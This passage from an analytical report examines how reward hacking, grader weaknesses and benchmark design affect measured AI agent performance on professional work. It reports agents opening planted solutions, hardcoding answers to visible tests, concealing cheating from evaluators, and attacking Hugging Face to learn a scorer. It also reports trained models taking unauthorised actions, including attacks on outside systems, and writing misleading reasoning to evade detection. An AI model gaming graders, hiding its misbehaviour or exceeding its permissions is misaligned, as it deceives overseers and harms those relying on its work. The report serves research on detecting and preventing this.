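A better judge does not solve the problem if the rubric omits something important. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model's medical answers with those of the model trained under the stronger judge. The three outside judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they did not. On seven-point scales, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher than the original for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

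This may be because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Less than 9% depended on whether claims were true or whether the answer avoided something undesirable. It is easier to list what a good answer contains than every way an answer could mislead. The printer rubric has the same gap, since none of its five items would penalise a memo that invented a reliability record to justify recommending Alder.

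An automated system generated the training rubrics, and careful experts might write more balanced ones. But even in HealthBench's rubrics, about three quarters of the weight rewarded answers for including something. The judges working without a rubric were also language models, so their preference for the original suggests lower quality but doesn't prove it.

These were single written answers, without tools or files, but the result affects how much to trust the transfer experiments. A model trained against a rubric and tested with the same kind of judge may improve partly by learning what the judge credits. This could explain part of the Corecraft model's gain on held-out tasks, but it is harder to explain the model's gain in a different shop this way, because that benchmark uses a different grader.

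### How often current agents take shortcuts

Outsiders can rarely inspect how developers train their strongest models, but they can test whether the finished models take shortcuts. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, added a folder containing the solution and the tests to each of 89 command-line tasks. A note in the folder explained what the files were for, and software recorded whether the agent opened them. The researchers ran each agent with no warning, with a general instruction not to exploit vulnerabilities, and with increasingly specific instructions. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent opened the planted files:

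| Model | No warning | General warning | Warning about a leak | Told not to open solutions or tests | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

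The first column may overstate the problem, because an agent may reasonably open a useful file in its working directory if nobody has told it not to. The second column is more worrying, because a developer or employer can always ask an agent not to cheat but can forbid a specific shortcut only after thinking of it. After the general warning, four of the five models took the shortcut about half as often, but Gemini took it more often.

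How often a model hacks its reward also depends heavily on the benchmark, so no single figure can describe how prone it is to reward hacking. Roth and colleagues ran four of the models on two other reward-hacking benchmarks. The models hacked 78% to 100% of the tasks on one, where the tests contradict the instructions, and at most 2% on the other. GLM-5.2 took the most shortcuts of the four on the planted-file test and the fewest on the benchmark with contradictory tests and instructions.

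An agent's score can diverge further from the quality of its work on larger projects. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build 30 pieces of software, from a small file reader to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests combined those features as a user would. Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests. Claude Code's pass rate was 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests, depending on how the researchers organised its repeated attempts. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap between visible and hidden pass rates grew by about 27 points with each tenfold increase in program size.

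Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, which is too broad. Making features work together is harder than making each work alone, so an agent could leave a gap after trying its best. Some cases were clearly reward hacking, such as a 2,900-line "compiler" that stored the answers to the visible tests. But in either case, a customer who sees only the passing tests gets a program that doesn't work.

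Shortcuts can even make it impossible to say how capable a model is. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task that it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same harness. It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallowed. The estimate depended on how METR counted those attempts:

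| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | Not stated |

Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly, while counting it as success credits work the model didn't do. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement, though it judged from other evidence that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. The same problem would affect any test of whether training in scored environments had improved a model's performance on long professional tasks.

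### Does the habit carry over?

In Surge AI's office experiment, the model seemed to carry good habits, such as checking its work, from office tasks to programming. A habit of working to satisfy the grader might carry over in the same way.

In July 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the attack for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. According to Greenblatt's summary, the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. That reason does not establish what caused the behaviour. METR wants future investigations to examine whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced such misbehaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent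 root cause investigations*.

Controlled experiments are better suited to finding a cause. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that models which learned reward hacking in its production coding environments also misbehaved in unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the study with open models at the UK government's AI Security Institute, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. In both studies, the model first learned of certain hacks from its instructions or from artificial documents added to its training. It then practised programming in environments where those hacks worked.

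The institute's four models, with between 7 and 120 billion parameters, learned to hack in most runs when their instructions described the hacks, despite also being asked not to use them. The wider effects were much less consistent. One of the worst-affected models, with 7 billion parameters, misbehaved an average of 12.8% of the time across six tests, mostly because of a 65% rate on a test of whether it would frame a colleague. A comparison model trained with the hacks disabled also became slightly more likely to misbehave, which makes the increase less certain. A 32-billion-parameter model showed a clearer increase, to about 6%. In one setting, the largest model misbehaved less after training than before.

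Part of the effect may also have come from the documents, because reading them increased misbehaviour in two of the four models before reinforcement learning began. Anthropic had not found this in its own study. Golechha and colleagues conclude that reward hacking can lead to serious misbehaviour elsewhere but does not do so reliably in open models.

Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic then tried a larger and more realistic version in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*. They trained a model the size of Claude Opus in 80 production environments that they knew to be hackable. In simulations, the trained model took harmful and unauthorised actions to get a high score, including attacks on outside computer systems. The model they started from never carried out such attacks. This comparison can't fully separate the effect of hacking from that of the rest of the training, and the researchers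 call reward hacking only a plausible risk factor in the recent incidents.

Where the model saw no clear grader, or could not raise its score by misbehaving, it appeared aligned, and Qi and colleagues found no sign of sabotage or self-preservation. Ordinary tests of its behaviour would therefore have missed the problem. Nobody has tested how such a model would act in an office. An office has no training grader, but it has managers who approve or reject work and targets such as the number of support tickets closed. If a model treats these as graders, it could misbehave there too.

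### Repairing graders and limiting the damage

Developers can find and repair many of the weaknesses that allow reward hacking, so it is not a reason to abandon scored environments. Several people told Barber and Denain that resistance to hacking was the most important quality of an environment, and one founder said that achieving it took many rounds of checking. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, the stronger judge gave much less undeserved credit but cost substantially more to run. Combining graders also helps, because a shortcut then has to get past all of them. In Xiaomi's programming tasks, for example, a high rating from a judging model cannot make up for failed tests.

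Developers can look for weaknesses in a rubric before training starts. *RubricArmor* (2026) simulates how a model might exploit a rubric, then repairs the rubric to catch the poor answers this produces. Other systems update the rubric during training, but they can respond only to behaviour the model has already shown.

Audits can also catch hacking during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has a stronger judge from a different model family regrade answers to unfamiliar questions every 20 steps, and checks for a growing gap between the two judges' scores. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal in the trained model itself that takes less compute to measure. They had the model write answers with the rubric in front of it, then measured the probability it assigned to the same answers without the rubric. This probability stopped rising around when the outside judges' scores peaked, so a developer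 could use it to decide when to stop training.

Some shortcuts will still get through. For these, Qi and colleagues recommend *inoculation prompting*, in which the developer asks for the unwanted behaviour during training so that the model is less likely to show it when nobody asks. The aim is to stop the hacking from spreading into other behaviour. It may not be a complete solution, because *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can only hide the misbehaviour until something in the context triggers it.

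It is unclear whether developers are succeeding in reducing reward hacking. In January 2026, Barber and Denain wrote that models had become better at avoiding it over the previous year. METR's finding about GPT-5.6 Sol came five months later. In an assessment of security incidents involving its own models, Anthropic wrote that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance, and that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove environments that encourage misbehaviour. On SpecBench, however, stronger models had smaller gaps between their scores on visible and hidden tests. A stronger model may need fewer shortcuts on a given task but be better at finding them on a task it can't do.

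A fall in detected hacking would also be hard to interpret. METR warns that future models might show less misbehaviour because they have learned to evade detection. The institute's experiments suggest how this could happen. When Golechha and colleagues penalised one model for drifting far from its starting point, it still learned to hack but more often wrote reasoning that described solving the problem properly.

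### Work that looks finished

The agent that invented references gives the manager a spreadsheet with 40 matched invoices, which looks more complete than the honest agent's 37 matches and list of problems. To tell them apart, the manager has to check the references against the bank statement, which is part of the work the agent was supposed to save. A supplier chasing an unpaid invoice will eventually expose the error, but an unsupported claim in a market analysis may never lead to a complaint.

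Research agents already present a similar problem, because a finished paper is often easier to obtain than the evidence needed to check it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 24 systems that carry out scientific research. Developers had released the code for 83% of them, but only 38% came with the records needed to reproduce a run.

An employer can require that evidence, for example by asking the invoice agent to link every reference to a line of the bank statement, then checking a random sample of the links. It also helps if the agent admits what it did. In one of Roth and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 5 read the planted solution, said so in its final report and offered to redo the task without it. An employer can't count on such admissions, because METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes concealed its misbehaviour.

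## How well do current agents do tasks taken from real professions?

An agent's training score can rise because it does the work better or because it has learned to get higher marks from the grader, so developers and employers need tests from outside the training environment. Since autumn 2025, several organisations have published benchmarks based on professional work, most of it outside programming. The best agents' headline scores on these benchmarks range from about 16% to 74%. Much of this spread comes from differences between the benchmarks, including how they define success.

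### Where the tasks come from

OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to US economic output, with 30 tasks for each occupation. In one task, the agent acts as an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer and prepares a quote in Excel. It receives a price list but has to look up the relevant World Health Organization standards on the web. Professionals compare the agent's result with a human expert's and choose the better one or declare a tie. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), written for Epoch AI, compares GDPval with APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index.

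APEX-Agents comes from the company Mercor, which had investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers write the tasks. In one task, the agent must decide whether the information exposed in a data breach counts as personal data under European privacy law. The folder it receives also contains privacy laws from outside the EU and files about an unrelated client. About 90% of the tasks end in a written answer, which a model checks against a rubric.

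The Remote Labor Index, by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses projects that freelancers had completed for clients on Upwork. Its 240 projects represent over 6,000 hours of work worth more than $140,000, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. One freelancer spent 60 hours making a 3D model and five animations of a pair of earbuds from photographs. Most of the work is in fields such as design, video, architecture and audio, because evaluators have to be able to see or hear the result.

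Agents' Last Exam (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of projects from 55 fields that had taken professionals days or weeks. Programs do most of the grading. In one manufacturing task, the agent plans a cutting tool's path. The grader gives zero if the tool would collide with anything, and otherwise measures how closely the finished part matches a reference.

*DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Surge AI with 50 healthcare and 80 finance tasks. In each task, the agent receives a short request, like one a colleague might send, and a folder that nearly always holds at least ten files. A Claude Opus 4.8 agent judges the result against a rubric that typically has about 50 criteria.

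| Benchmark | Source of tasks | Average human time | What the agent receives | Judge | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Written by experts | 7 hours | Detailed brief, few files | Human experts | At least as good as a professional's result |
| APEX-Agents | Written by experts and made harder for models | 2 hours | Clear instruction, cluttered folder | Model with a rubric | Meets the rubric |
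| Remote Labor Index | Completed freelance projects | 29 hours | Client's brief and input files | Human evaluators | At least as good as the freelancer's result |
| Agents' Last Exam | Experts' past projects | Days or weeks | Instruction, files and professional software | Mostly programs | Full credit |
| DayJob | Written by professionals | 14 hours (healthcare), 17 hours (finance) | Short request, cluttered folder | Model with a rubric | Meets every criterion |

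Some of these times are more reliable than others. Experts did the GDPval tasks and some of the APEX-Agents tasks to measure how long the tasks took. The freelancers reported their own hours, and the DayJob figures are estimates.

### Recent scores

GDPval's official results are the oldest of the five. In February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had the top score, 74% (60% wins and 14% ties). TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* pointed out that OpenAI's launch materials for GPT-6 Astra in September gave no GDPval result.

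The APEX-Agents scores below come from *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents*, in which the Tencent and Fudan team ran its own tests of existing models. The Agents' Last Exam scores come from Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a leaderboard for a revised version of the benchmark. The leaderboard is undated but includes Google's Gemini 4 models.

| Benchmark | Date | Leading scores |
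|---|---|---|
| GDPval (wins and ties) | February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro 74% |
| APEX-Agents | October 2026 | Claude Opus 5 42.7%, GPT-5.6 Sol 37.5% |
| Remote Labor Index | Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3%, GPT-5.5 6.3% |
| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | Autumn 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon 45.9%, Claude Opus 5.5 43.4%, Kimi 3.1 Pro 43.4%, GPT-6 Astra 42.6% |
| DayJob, healthcare | 23 September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 24.7%, GPT-6 Astra 11.6%, Claude Fable 5.1 9.6% |
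| DayJob, finance | 23 September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 23.9%, GPT-6 Astra 21.5%, Claude Fable 5.1 19.8% |

These leaders are far ahead of most models. Across the 30 configurations that Finley and colleagues tested, the median pass rate was 0.6% for healthcare attempts and 2.5% for finance attempts.

GDPval no longer separates strong models well. When the Tencent and Fudan team scored it by rubric, Claude Opus 5 got 91.0, GPT-5.6 Sol 90.1 and the open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro 88.4. On APEX-Agents, which has more room for improvement, the same three models passed 42.7%, 37.5% and 32.1% of tasks.

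Some GDPval tasks have also become easier over time. Brand and Burnham estimate that about 5% are set in a time that has since passed. One task is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025 as if it were still in the future, but an agent can now look up what happened.

### Two figures for Agents' Last Exam

In June 2026, Sun and colleagues reported that agents passed on average under 1% of tasks in the hardest tier of Agents' Last Exam. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* later gave a pass rate of 26.7% for both Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on a different set of tasks from the same benchmark.

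Sun and colleagues sorted the public tasks into three tiers. The table shows how the strongest configuration, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness, did on each. A few tasks belong to more than one tier.

| Tier | Tasks | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Near-Term (agents can already do part of the work) | 67 | 38.1% |
| Full-Spectrum (at least one task from every field) | 55 | 22.7% |
| Last-Exam (the hardest work) | 38 | 0% |
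| All public tasks | 152 | 24.0% |

No configuration passed more than one of the 38 hardest tasks, even though the best overall pass rate was 24.0%. The later 26.7% is also an overall rate, so it does not show that agents had solved the hardest tasks.

It may not cover all the public tasks either. The Tencent and Fudan team describe their test as the full set, but nearly all the pass rates they report correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 105 (26.7%, for example, is 28 tasks). Sun and colleagues tested agents on a subset of exactly that size, made up of the tasks that run on Linux, and their best agent passed 23.3%. If the later team used this subset, the newer models passed only three or four more tasks than that agent.

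The latest scores on Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* also need care, because the set of tasks has changed. On the archived leaderboard for the earlier version, which had 147 public tasks, Opus 5.5 passed 38.2% and GPT-6 Astra 34.2%. On the revised version, which has 122 tasks, they passed 43.4% and 42.6%. For Opus 5.5, that is about 56 tasks before the revision and 53 after it. If the revision mainly removed tasks, most of the removed tasks were ones Opus 5.5 had failed, either because they were hard or because they were faulty. The 24.0% from June should therefore be compared with 38.2%, which is still a large improvement in a few months.

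### Why the scores differ so much

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index define success in almost the same way: human evaluators decide whether the agent's work is at least as good as a professional's. Yet in February 2026 the top score was 74% on GDPval and 4% on the Remote Labor Index. The scoring rule can't explain that gap, so most of it must come from the tasks or the conditions in which agents attempted them. GDPval tasks mostly involve research and writing and produce Office files, while Remote Labor Index projects mostly produce something visual, and models are generally weaker with images, video and 3D objects than with text.

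The scoring rule matters much more for DayJob. An agent that meets 49 of 50 criteria fails, so its pass rate can be low even when its work is mostly right. If an attempt could pass with 90% of the criteria, Opus 5.5's pass rate would rise from 24.7% to 62.4% in healthcare and from 23.9% to 58.3% in finance. GDPval's rubrics have about 47 items on average. If GDPval also required every item, a model with a 91% chance of meeting each one independently would pass only about 1% of attempts on a 47-item rubric. Errors tend to occur together, so the true figure would be higher, but still far below 91%.

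It is hard to say which rule is closer to what an employer needs. A missing detail in a long memo may be trivial, but some criteria are decisive. In one DayJob task, an agent checks whether a fund's first reports are ready to send to the client. One of the 20 criteria requires the agent to recommend holding the reports until someone corrects a price. Finley and colleagues point out that an agent could fail only this criterion and still meet 95% of the rubric. DayJob's criteria have equal weight, so a lower threshold lets through serious errors as well as minor ones.

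The choice of tasks also affects the scores. Mercor's reviewers used language models to help make the APEX-Agents tasks harder, and Brand and Burnham are unsure how well the final tasks represent ordinary work in those professions. An agent that passes 42.7% of them might still complete most of a consultant's routine assignments. The Remote Labor Index avoids this problem by using projects that clients had paid for, but it includes only projects whose results evaluators can see or hear, which excludes much remote work.

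### From 2.5% to 15.8% on freelance projects

When the Remote Labor Index appeared in October 2025, the best agent matched or beat the freelancer on six of the 240 projects (2.5%). By mid-2026, Fable 5 did so on 38 projects (15.8%), according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

Conditions for agents improved over the same period. The first agents had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. The newer ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a graphics processor when the work required one. They could also operate programs by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Because agents tended to overrate their own work, the Center for AI Safety added a second agent that inspected it as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision.

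The Center for AI Safety did not run the older models with all these improvements, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from better models. However, Claude Opus 4.5 already had a longer time limit and more preinstalled software when it scored about 4%, as Brand and Burnham note, so those two changes alone were not enough for a high score. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 ran in the same upgraded harness, and Fable 5 scored nearly twice as high. Fable 5 had a spending limit of $150 per project, compared with $50 for Opus 4.8, but it also cost more to run, and the Center for AI Safety set both limits so that agents would seldom reach them.

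Even the best agent failed to match the freelancer on 84% of projects. In one project, the client wanted a new 3D model and realistic images of an engagement ring with a differently shaped stone. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier agents' attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. The Center for AI Safety showed three of Fable 5's results, for the ring, an advertisement and a floor plan, and judged that a client would not accept any of them as finished work.

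### An automated judge that overrated new models

Human evaluation of these projects is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tested whether an agent could do it instead. The agent opened both the AI's work and the freelancer's in the appropriate applications, inspected them, and decided whether a client would accept the AI's version. The researchers set its threshold using four earlier systems, so that its overall acceptance rate matched the 3.3% that human evaluators had given them. They then applied it, unchanged, to two newer models:

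| Model | Human evaluators | Automated judge | Judge's rate relative to human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier systems, used to set the threshold | 3.3% | about 3% | about 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | about 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | about 2.3 |

Even if the judge passed all the GPT-5.5 work that the human evaluators accepted, about two thirds of what it passed was work they had rejected. Other reasonable thresholds produced similar overestimates of how much of the work the systems could do. The judge was still useful for comparing systems, because it ranked them in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

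The Center for AI Safety's explanation is that checking this kind of work requires the same skills as doing it. A judge has to operate professional software competently, which is still one of the things agents do worst. In one architecture project, for example, the client wanted a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was misshapen and had no surface textures. Only someone who opened the 3D file could see that the picture was fake.

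This result also matters for training, where a judge's verdict often determines the reward. The medical models that trained under a weak judge learned to exploit its mistakes. The Center for AI Safety's judge overrated GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 even though they had presumably never trained against it, since the center built it for evaluation. A judge that matches human opinion at the start of training may become less accurate as the model's work becomes more polished.

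APEX-Agents and DayJob also use model judges, but for narrower questions. It is easier to check whether a memo reports an overstatement of about $25.7 million than whether a client would accept an animation, which is why Brand and Burnham consider a model judge reasonable for APEX-Agents. DayJob's judge can also open files and redo calculations. The absolute pass rates would still be more convincing if human experts had confirmed a sample of the verdicts, especially since an Anthropic model judges a benchmark on which another Anthropic model leads.

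### Longer projects were not harder

When METR estimates a model's time horizon, it assumes that tasks which take people longer are harder for agents. The Center for AI Safety tested this assumption on the Remote Labor Index. It grouped projects by how long the freelancer had taken. If the assumption held, each model's success rate would fall as projects got longer, but the rates stayed flat or rose slightly, so the center concluded that it could not calculate a meaningful time horizon for this work.

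The time a person needs for a task seems to be a poor measure of its difficulty for agents when the work varies this much. Agents still can't do some things that take a skilled person little time, such as transcribing music or testing a video game as it runs. They need only minutes to produce some digital art or code that would take a person hours. Brand and Burnham suggest that many of the multimedia projects take people so long because they involve a lot of fiddly detail. An agent may be able to produce some of that detail with a short program, so a project that takes a person 60 hours may not take an agent especially many steps.

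The freelancers' estimates of their hours may be inaccurate, although Brand and Burnham note that the estimates correlate well with what clients paid. There were also few successes to analyse (15 projects for GPT-5.5, 20 for Opus 4.8 and 38 for Fable 5), so the analysis could have missed a gentle decline, though probably not a steep one.

An 11-hour time horizon on METR's coding tasks therefore does not mean that an agent can complete half of 11-hour projects in architecture or video. Similarly, agents score much higher on GDPval than on APEX-Agents, even though GDPval tasks take people more than three times as long.

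### Delegated tasks and whole jobs

Brand and Burnham expect progress on GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index to correlate with real usefulness, but they do not think high scores would show that agents could replace the people who do these jobs. The agent receives one instruction and returns one set of results. It can't ask the client what they want or revise the work after feedback, whereas real projects often begin with an unclear goal and change along the way. It also works with data stripped of confidential and personal details, and without the context of a company's wider policies and strategy. The Remote Labor Index is probably closer to normal practice in this last respect, since freelancers often know little about a client's business.

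If agents could do nearly all tasks taken from real professions, professionals would likely do less of the work themselves and spend more of their time planning, delegating and checking. This change has been compared to what coding agents have done to programming. On DayJob, an attempt by Opus 5.5 costs about $7 in healthcare and $11 in finance, very little compared with 14 to 17 hours of a professional's time. But only about one attempt in four meets every criterion, so someone qualified has to check which attempts do.

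DayJob, published seven months after Brand and Burnham's analysis, removes some of the help they criticised. GDPval's public prompts average 337 words, while DayJob's requests average 49 in healthcare and 81 in finance, and the agent has to work out from the files what the request involves. Finley and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-5 did worse on GDPval when the prompt no longer explained where to find the data and how to approach the task.

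Some DayJob requests also contain a mistaken assumption that the agent has to notice. In the task about a fund's first reports, someone had read a share price in South African cents as a price in rand, so a holding worth about $260,000 appeared to be worth $26 million. GPT-5.6 Sol found two smaller pricing errors, totaling about $132,000, and recommended delaying the reports because of them. It did not flag the misread share price, and wrote that it had found no other reason to delay.

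In another task, a clinician asks an agent to look at a patient's test results before sending the patient home with steroids for Bell's palsy, a usually temporary facial weakness. The records also mention neck pain and slightly slurred speech, which could be signs of a torn artery and possibly a stroke. GPT-5.6 Sol noted this possibility, but reasoned that "I shouldn't question the diagnosis unless necessary" and supported the discharge. A Grok model given the same records recommended emergency evaluation.

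Training may have contributed to GPT-5.6 Sol's deference, since an agent that practises only on tasks with sound instructions is never rewarded for challenging them. But two examples can't establish the cause. DayJob also keeps the one-shot format, so the agent can't ask for clarification, and a colleague has already decided that the work needs doing.

### Weak harnesses and missing ability

Scores can also be too low because the harness limits the model. Brand and Burnham suspected that this happened in both the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents. In APEX-Agents, the model has to choose among 79 tools, many of which are thin wrappers around well-known Python libraries for editing documents and slides. A model has probably learned the libraries in pretraining, but it has to learn the tools during the task. Brand and Burnham expect that a general coding harness such as Claude Code would produce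 better results.

Sun and colleagues compared how much the model and the harness affected pass rates on Agents' Last Exam. When they kept the OpenClaw harness and changed the model, the overall pass rate ranged from 4.3% to 21.1%, a spread of 16.8 percentage points. When they changed the harness instead, the spread was 4.9 points with GPT-5.5 and 7.2 points with Claude Opus 4.7, which passed 13.2% of tasks in Claude Code and 20.4% in Cursor. The model therefore mattered two to three times as much as the harness. However, all the harnesses were well developed, so a poor one could have a larger effect.

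Sun and colleagues used language models to classify the failed attempts by Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, excluding those that ran out of time or computing resources. The agent chose the wrong strategy in 30% of cases, lacked specialist knowledge in 25%, and gave up early or left out required work in 17%, so better software would not fix most of these failures. Trouble with graphical software accounted for only 4%, though this may be too low because agents often avoided graphical programs and wrote scripts instead, even when a graphical program was the main tool for the task, as it was for 34% of the public tasks.

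Sun and colleagues conclude that missing domain knowledge is the main obstacle, but poor strategy is slightly more common in their figures. Which problem is bigger affects what further training might achieve. Surge AI's experiments suggest that practice in scored environments can make agents more persistent and more careful about requirements. There is less evidence that it can teach a model specialist knowledge it lacks.

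### What the scores can't say about reinforcement learning

These benchmarks can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning because finished models differ in too many other ways. Claude Opus 5 passed 8.4% of DayJob's healthcare attempts, while Opus 5.5 passed 24.7%. Anthropic may have used more scored environments for the newer model, but it may also have changed the pretraining data, the examples the model learned to imitate, or how much the model reasons before it acts, any of which could have raised the score. To measure that effect, a developer would have to test two versions of the same model that differed only in their reinforcement learning, as the smaller transfer experiments did.

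Differences between fields are equally hard to interpret. On Agents' Last Exam, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 both scored highest in computational mathematics and in agriculture and the environment, and lowest in education. Sun and colleagues think one reason may be that agents get far more practice during training with tools for code-related work than with tools for specialised professions. That would fit the view that agents mainly improve at what they practise. But pretraining also covers these fields unevenly, and code-related work is better suited to the tools agents use best.

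A high score may not mean that an agent's skills transfer broadly, because developers can train on tasks that resemble the test, as NVIDIA did with GDPval. Scale AI helped create the Remote Labor Index, and Surge AI created DayJob. Both companies also sell training material to AI developers, so a developer may be able to buy practice tasks much like those in the tests.

Keeping test tasks secret only partly solves this problem. Agents' Last Exam withholds about 90% of its tasks, and the Remote Labor Index has published only 10 of its 240 projects, which makes it difficult to train on the answers. Surge AI, by contrast, has published all of DayJob's healthcare tasks and asks developers not to train on them. Even when tasks are secret, developers can build hundreds of similar ones, and outsiders rarely know which tasks a model has practised.

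## What does a job contain that a scored task leaves out?

Even a benchmark no developer had trained on would test only work that someone had already chosen, described and assigned. Professionals also spend part of the week on problems nobody has described yet, and on work they submitted months ago.

### An accountant's week

Suppose an accountant at a furniture manufacturer is closing the books for September. The table compares some of her work in an ordinary week with the tasks a developer might make from it.

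| What the accountant does | What the environment would contain | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Notices that freight costs rose 12% although the firm shipped no more furniture | An instruction to explain the rise, with the invoices | Finding the problem |
| Gets the heads of sales and production to agree on how to divide the warehouse rent between products | An instruction to divide the rent by floor area | Settling an unclear aim with other people |
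| Matches supplier statements with the ledger, knowing that one supplier always bills a month late | The same task, with the files | Knowledge that exists only inside the firm |
| Decides how much money to set aside for warranty claims | The same task, scored against an expert's figure | Delayed consequences, since the claims arrive over two years |
| Answers an auditor's question about an entry she made in March, and corrects it | Usually nothing | Responsibility after delivery |
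| Lowers a branch manager's sales forecast because his last four were too high | The current forecast and sales records | Learning over months |

The tasks in the middle column can be hard. In a tax version of DayJob, Finley and colleagues count an attempt as a pass if it meets 95% of the rubric, and the best model passes 10.8% of attempts. But part of the job is already done by the time the agent gets its instruction. An agent told to explain a rise in freight costs doesn't have to notice the rise, which the accountant found among several hundred lines of figures. Similarly, if the instruction is to divide the rent by floor area, people at the firm have already settled on that method. There is no single correct method for a firm's internal reports, and the head of sales may prefer another because this one makes bulky sofas look less profitable.

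How much this matters depends on the job. Most of a payroll clerk's work comes as well-defined tasks, but very little of a finance director's does.

### When responsibility ends

*Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agents that do digital work, classifies work by when the agent's responsibility for it can end. For a simple task, responsibility ends when the agent delivers the result. For other work, it continues until someone else approves or contributes, or it resumes when later events affect the result. It can also last for an agreed period, whatever the agent delivers in the meantime.

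How long a worker is responsible for something is separate from how long the work takes. An accountant may need two days to match the supplier statements, but she has finished once they match. Checking that the firm still meets the conditions of its bank loan may take her ten minutes a week, but she remains responsible for it until the firm repays the loan.

The survey also classifies work by how much the agent has to find out while doing it, including which files matter, who has changed them, and what it has permission to do. In one simulated bank, for example, a customer asks the agent to unlock a card. The agent has to find out from the bank's policy and the card's status that it isn't allowed to unlock the card because of a security hold, and then offer to refer the customer to the security team.

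Some existing environments require the agent to do more than deliver a file. In τ-bench, the agent must get a simulated customer's confirmation before making certain changes. In OSWorld 2.0, a revised budget arrives in a team chat while the agent is working on a purchase order. VibeLifeBench covers several simulated weeks and makes some changes without notifying the agent, so the agent has to keep checking for them. These features are harder to build than a folder of files, but developers can score them.

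### Twenty steps at 98%

A job also lasts longer than a scored task, so an agent with a low error rate is more likely to make a mistake at some point. Suppose closing the books each month takes 20 steps, and an agent gets each one right 98% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting all 20 right is 0.98^20, or about 67%, so about one month in three would contain an error. The chance of getting through a whole year, or 240 steps, without an error is under 1%.

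These figures improve considerably if the agent checks its work. If it finds and corrects half its errors, the error rate per step falls to 1%, and about 82% of months are free of errors. If it corrects nine out of ten, the share of error-free months rises to 96%, and the chance of a year without an error rises to about 62%.

The benefit of checking depends on having something independent to check against. Comparing payments with a bank statement will reveal a mistyped one, but recalculating the warranty provision from the same mistaken assumption will reproduce the wrong figure. Real errors are also unlikely to be independent of each other, because one misunderstanding can affect many steps. If errors cluster, more months will be free of them than calculated, but an agent that misunderstands the work is less likely to notice its mistakes.

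What the agent checks also matters. Xu and colleagues distinguish four stages of an action: the agent attempts it, the software accepts it, it takes effect, and the agent verifies the effect. An agent that stops at the second stage may record a supplier as paid when the bank has only received the instruction. Some errors can't be found until later. October's bank statement may reveal a mistake in September's accounts, but an agent whose attempt ended in September can no longer correct it. People are reliable partly because they remain responsible for their work and can fix such mistakes when they appear.

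### Four fifths of the hours

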